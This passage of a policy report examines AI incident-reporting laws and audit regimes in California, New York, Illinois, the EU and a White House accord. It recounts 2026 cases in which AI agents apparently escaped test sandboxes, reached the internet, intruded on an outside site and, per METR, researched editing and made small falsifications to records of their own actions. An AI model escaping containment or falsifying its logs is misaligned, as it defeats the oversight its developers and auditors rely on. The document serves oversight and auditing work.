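In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the intrusion met all three, partly because they were unsure whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August report largely resolved that doubt. Agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

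The second element is probably met too, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill.

That leaves catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but the harm was far below that level. The Next Web cites a Politico report that the incident did not trigger the California law. OpenAI's duty to report therefore seems arguable but not clear, and a cautious company would have filed a report. The case for requiring a report from Anthropic is weaker, because its models mostly believed they were in a simulation and the company found no deliberate attempt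 to escape.

In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that this period can begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer will have only 24 hours.

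The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health or property.

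This table shows when a first report would have been due if the reporting period had started on the day each company identified its models' role.

| Rule | OpenAI (from July 20) | Anthropic (from July 24) | Was a report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | August 4 | August 8 | Arguable for OpenAI, probably not for Anthropic |
| New York, 72 hours | July 23 | July 27 | No, the law was not in force |
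| EU code, 5 days | July 25 | July 29 | Only if the law covers internal testing |

California might have learned little even from a report on the OpenAI incident. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers filling in the state's form give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI voluntarily published more than that. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers also explain how they detected the incident, how long detection took and whether similar incidents came before. Nuclear plants already have to describe earlier similar events. The same requirement would have led OpenAI to disclose the warning signs from May.

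Arnold and Llerena also want developers to report unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone is harmed. A nuclear-style rule could require a report when an agent reaches the internet from an environment that should have no access. The reporting period would have started in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed this happening, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

A rule like that would produce many more reports, so a regulator would need enough staff to pick out the serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study of how California should carry out its law, treats this sorting as one of the state's main design choices. Developers could send a short notice quickly and a full explanation weeks later, as nuclear plants do.

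California's first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because the threshold is so high, a count of zero would be very weak evidence about how often AI systems escape control.

### The European Commission's response

In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had found the documents volunteered by the companies to be insufficient.

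On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any organizations in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, after the incidents.

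The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Legal experts argued in October that the incidents might fall outside the law because they happened during tests. Stanciuc's article gives the opposing view that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

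The exemption looks strongest for the OpenAI model that drove most of the attack, because the company never planned to release it. It would be weaker for any model already on sale in the EU. But if the exemption covers every internal test, developers could keep their most capable models, which regulators know least about, outside the reporting rules as long as they used them only for research.

### Testing for incidents that nobody reported

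An auditor looking for incidents that a company left out of its reports has to start from other records and check for a matching report. Financial auditors look for hidden debts the same way. The 2026 incidents left traces in several places.

| Source | What to look for | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security tickets | Serious tickets with no matching report | OpenAI's security incident of July 5 |
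| Access and network logs | Connections from systems that should be isolated | Internet access during Anthropic's tests |
| Halted jobs | Jobs that someone stopped, or that ended early for no clear reason | Many agents' runs ended early on July 12, and METR did not know why |
| Staff interviews | Events that people remember but nobody escalated | The OpenAI team that noticed unauthorized access in May |

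Halted jobs are useful to auditors because stopping a large job is expensive, so someone usually had a good reason for doing it. The compute-use log would show when a job ended, and the auditor could ask who stopped it and why. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23. An auditor who saw the gap in the log would have asked about it even if the company had never published anything about the halt.

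Random sampling works badly for tickets because serious incidents are rare. If 20 of 20,000 tickets describe unreported incidents, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore read every ticket that staff rated serious, then sample the rest in case someone marked a serious incident as minor.

Comparing two sources can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose the tickets reveal 20 reportable incidents and the interviews reveal 15, with ten in common. The interviews caught half of the incidents in the tickets, so they probably caught about half of all incidents. That suggests a total of 30, of which five appear in neither source:

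Estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

If the company reported only 12 incidents, it has a serious reporting problem. The method, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two sources are independent. That is doubtful here, because a dramatic incident is more likely both to produce a ticket and to be remembered. The true total would then be higher than the estimate.

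The auditor also needs to know that the records are complete before searching them. A compute-use log could help, because the auditor could compare its list of test jobs with the stored transcripts and ask about any job that has no transcript.

The agents under investigation may have edited the evidence, a newer problem raised by METR's finding about falsified transcripts. An auditor should compare the agents' transcripts with records the agents could not access, such as logs from separate network equipment. The falsifications METR found were small, but an agent with broader access could do more damage.

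Interviews work best if staff don't fear punishment. A confidential channel like NASA's could collect near misses from technicians and researchers at many companies, then share the lessons without naming anyone. Arnold and Llerena suggest laws could let companies submit anonymous, combined reports. The organization running the channel should not also issue fines. Mandatory reports and protection for whistleblowers would still be needed alongside the channel, since an employee who helped hide an incident is unlikely to volunteer it.

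### Who reports when operator and developer differ

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires the AI developer to report incidents. At a site like Abilene, that duty falls on OpenAI rather than on Crusoe, which built the site, or Oracle, which runs the cloud service. The developer usually knows the most about what its model was doing, but the operator may be the first to notice strange network traffic or a misused password.

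Anthropic's incidents show how information can fail to pass between two companies. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the test environments, which the outside evaluation firm Irregular ran, did have it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the companies, and neither noticed until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. If Irregular had noticed in April and said nothing, Anthropic could have argued that its own reporting clock had not started.

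American nuclear rules place reporting duties on both plant license holders and their suppliers. A license holder must report events at its plant even if a contractor caused them, and suppliers must separately tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about defects in their parts that could create a substantial safety hazard. In the EU, cloud and data center companies have a similar duty under NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. But the directive mainly covers incidents that affect the companies' own services, and an AI agent running in a data center could attack someone else without disrupting those services.

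For AI, a contract could require the data center operator to tell the developer about suspicious activity within 24 hours, and the law could count the developer's reporting deadline from when the operator first notices the activity. The operator would also need the right to report directly to the regulator in case the developer does nothing. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an operator there could do so too, though it isn't required to report.

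An operator can claim to have reported every serious incident that its own staff and monitoring found. It shouldn't extend that claim to every incident involving its customers' models unless the customers agree to tell it about them and an auditor can check their records too.

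## Laws and agreements that require outside auditors

So far, companies have invited most of the outside reviews of AI companies. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California will approve auditors but won't require anyone to use them. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. The European Commission can test models itself or appoint experts to do it.

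| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Auditors who apply for state approval | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own safety framework | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | Whether AI systems work as their designers intended | Compliance with the act, and serious risks |
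| Who picks and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The Commission |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | No rule | No duty to publish | The Commission |
| After a bad finding | Possible fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Possible evidence in a lawsuit | Review by a board committee | Restriction or recall of the model, fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales |

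### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and it goes further than the other two by requiring an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

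Under an Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whether a developer needs an audit depends on its revenue and on how much computing it used to train a model. The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. The example site with 100,000 chips could perform that many operations in about a month. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue would not need an audit, however capable its model was.

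Each covered developer has to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the developer describes how it tests models for catastrophic risks, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally, among other topics. The auditor checks whether the developer followed this framework and the law's rules on transparency. Because the developer decides what to promise on each topic the legislature chose, a vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one.

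The audit doesn't cover the section of the Illinois law that requires developers to report incidents. The auditor therefore has to check that the developer follows its process for handling incidents, but not that it reported every incident to the state. Illinois would let a developer follow an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law required audits of incident reporting, which the Illinois law does not.

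The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on site and take no copies.

In the report, which the lead auditor signs, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests,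 so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, but the law doesn't explain how.

A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or skipping the audit, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save money even after paying the fine. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

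### California

California's SB 813 regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text the governor approved on September 9, 2026. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Applicants must also describe the tests and methods they plan to use.

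An approved auditor may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. The agency has to write procedures for suspending or removing auditors, for instance over misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. Each approved auditor sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The report doesn't have to include what the auditor found at any company.

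A developer could hire an approved auditor to check its compliance with SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models. If someone later sued the developer over harm from its AI, the audit would be relevant to the case but wouldn't decide it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a summary of an early version of the bill, which would have given developers far more protection. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. Legislators were probably wise to drop this presumption, because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier before anyone knew which certifiers were good.

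A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. It bars unregistered people and companies from conducting or offering AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that the registry will set standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Virginia's legislature has asked a state commission to study licensing AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

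### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems function as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems and to have an independent board committee review progress on internal controls.

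The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the White House published on December 3:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

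The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors may use. An auditor could help a company write clear standards in the meantime, but would then be checking its own work. The audits have no deadline, so a company could meet every date without its auditor finishing an audit.

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

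### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models on the EU market. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer has to test it and reduce any serious risks. The act doesn't require a yearly outside audit, but the European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts who are independent of all AI developers to do so. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including the source code.

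If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to its model. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, the limit would be $600 million, 600 times the Illinois limit for a first violation.

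The EU's approach avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a developer hires its own auditor. But the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model, so a developer could go years without an evaluation. Illinois, by contrast, will require an annual audit of every covered developer.

### What these rules miss at data centers

None of the four laws and agreements requires an auditor to visit a data center or examine a compute-use log. They also don't require audits of operators that aren't developers. They cover Google, Meta and SpaceX, which run their own data centers, because of the companies' models. At Abilene, they cover OpenAI but not Crusoe or Oracle. US export rules apply to some operators, but only to control who gets or uses the chips.

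The AI Act comes closest to requiring compute records. Developers have to document how much computing they used for training, how long training took and roughly how much energy the model consumed, and the Commission can ask for these records. The act doesn't require the cloud provider to confirm the developer's compute figures. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer also has to protect its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

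The Illinois law also depends on compute figures, because a developer has to know whether its model passed 10²⁶ operations. Since the law contains no procedure for checking the figure, a developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could declare 9 × 10²⁵ and avoid the audit.

An auditor in Illinois might still be able to get some compute records. The framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, including those it uses only internally, so the auditor could argue that allocation records are "reasonably necessary" to find out which models exist. The developer could reply that a list of models is enough. Even if the auditor won that argument at OpenAI, the law would not give the auditor a right to see Oracle's copy of the records.

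Legislators could close part of this gap without regulating data centers directly. They could require each developer to list its training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and to obtain a statement from its cloud provider showing how many chip-hours the developer used. The auditor could then compare the list with the statement. For a developer that owns its chips, the auditor would need the data center's logs and meters.

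As they stand, the four instruments mostly help check evaluation commitments. They provide very little evidence about what the chips at a site computed or whether anyone ran a restricted workload.

### Public or private auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares how nine industries divide auditing between officials and private companies. The cases include aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio equipment and company accounts. The paper scores each industry with rough indicators, such as the number of news stories about its risks and how far a few companies dominate the market.

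Governments tend to do more of the auditing when possible harm is severe or poorly understood, claims are costly to check, information is sensitive and the market is concentrated. In the United States, for example, public bodies judge the results of cybersecurity audits at nuclear plants. Private parties do most of the checking of radio equipment and company accounts, because there is too much for officials to check and mistakes cause less harm.

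From these cases, Stein and colleagues derived a three-step test:

1. **Criticality.** Does the audit need an auditor that the company didn't choose? A company should pick its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardized.
2. **Efficiency.** Who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could build them up? Private auditors suit a large number of audits that involve little sensitive information.
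3. **Suitable auditors.** Which type of auditor fits the first two answers? The choices are a public body, an auditor appointed by one, an auditor picked by the company, and the company's own staff.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings and concern critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private auditors under public oversight could check companies' governance and security, and test models from the outside.

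Nine cases are too few to establish which arrangement works best. The comparison describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well the audits work, and its indicators are crude. Its questions are still useful for audits of computing resources, which the paper mentions but doesn't assess. These audits seem critical, because chip logs can reveal trade secrets, dishonest operators are hard to catch and no standard method exists. There are few very large data centers to audit, so efficiency doesn't rule out a public body. A public auditor, or a private one appointed by the government, therefore seems best for these data centers.

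The Illinois audits mainly cover governance, which Stein and colleagues would also leave to private auditors. But Stein and colleagues would have a public body accredit those auditors and punish poor work, and the Illinois law provides for neither.

The industries' histories also suggest starting with public auditors. In aviation, medicine and several other fields, public bodies learned enough from their access to companies to write standards, and private auditors later took over some of the work. American states are starting with private auditors before standards exist. Officials in Illinois may learn less from the early audits because they will normally get only redacted reports.

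### Too few auditors and too much choice

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff to audit the American AI industry, which they valued at $25 billion in 2024. Gathering evidence about a single threat might take up to a dozen people. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, and AI audits may need a similar share. Many of the best candidates already work for AI companies.

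Some of the rules make allowances for this shortage. In Illinois, an auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in AI safety, so an accounting firm might qualify by hiring a few specialists. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators, but exempts developers that searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

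Training more auditors would ease the shortage, but could also make it easier to find a lenient one. Suppose a developer's compliance is doubtful, and each auditor has a 30% chance of approving it. If the state assigned the auditor, the developer would have a 30% chance of passing. If the developer could ask three auditors for their views before hiring one, it would have a 66% chance of finding one who would approve it. With ten auditors, the chance would be 97%. Auditors may not reveal their views so openly, but the developer could still choose one with a reputation for leniency.

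An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Stein and colleagues cite, shows that this problem is real and that governments can reduce it. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

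Illinois law has few protections against developers shopping for a lenient auditor. A developer can change auditors every year without explaining why, whereas American public companies have to disclose when they replace an auditor and whether they had disagreed with the old one. The law also bans auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer without defining the term, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a firm that sells consulting to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron, or one that accepts free computing credits, as METR did from OpenAI.

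Accreditation could help if the accrediting body removes lenient auditors. California's agency will be able to remove them, but its criteria aren't due until the day the Illinois audits become mandatory. BSA (2026), a software industry group, opposed SB 813 partly because it sets few minimum qualifications. Applicants don't need a certain amount of experience, a record of similar work or independently validated methods. BSA prefers international standards and accreditation. Its members include OpenAI and Oracle, which might face audits, and EY, which sells audits.

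BSA is right that the qualifications are missing, but California's agency can still add them when it writes the criteria. Waiting for international bodies could take longer. They have published more than 20 AI standards, but in September there was still none for a rigorous AI audit.

### Flexible promises and common standards

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that voluntary audits prove little without a common standard. The White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and customers could mistake a good result on a narrow question for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work.

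Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain customers if accreditation became the norm. The criticism is still convincing, because the accord would let a company hire an auditor for one small test and count the promise as kept. Some private standards are starting to appear. Desai points to a new service from the American accountants' association and a partner, which combines SOC 2 examinations with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

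The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the accord more favorably. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves some questions unanswered. Flexible promises are attractive in a field that changes this fast, because a testing method written into law could be obsolete before the first audit. BSA makes a related argument against SB 813, that approving auditors now could favor particular methods before the field has matured.

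Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects self-regulation. In remarks quoted by Duball, he says the risks will fall only with strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

In their study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and coauthors take a middle position they call "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies would check their claims. They warn that acting too early could lock in bad policies, while acting too late could leave society exposed. They recommend that California strengthen its evaluators and auditors, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

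The study also treats the level of detail in developers' frameworks as a choice that will shape the law for years. That detail may matter even more in Illinois, where the auditor will measure a developer against its own framework. An auditor can more easily check a promise to run a named test before any internal use than a promise to test models "appropriately".

The case for flexibility is strongest for tests of AI models, because a good test can become useless within a year if newer models recognize it or it is too easy for them. The case is weaker for compute records, because methods for counting chips, adding up chip-hours and comparing logs with bills change slowly. Regulators could standardize those methods now and still let auditors choose how to test the models.
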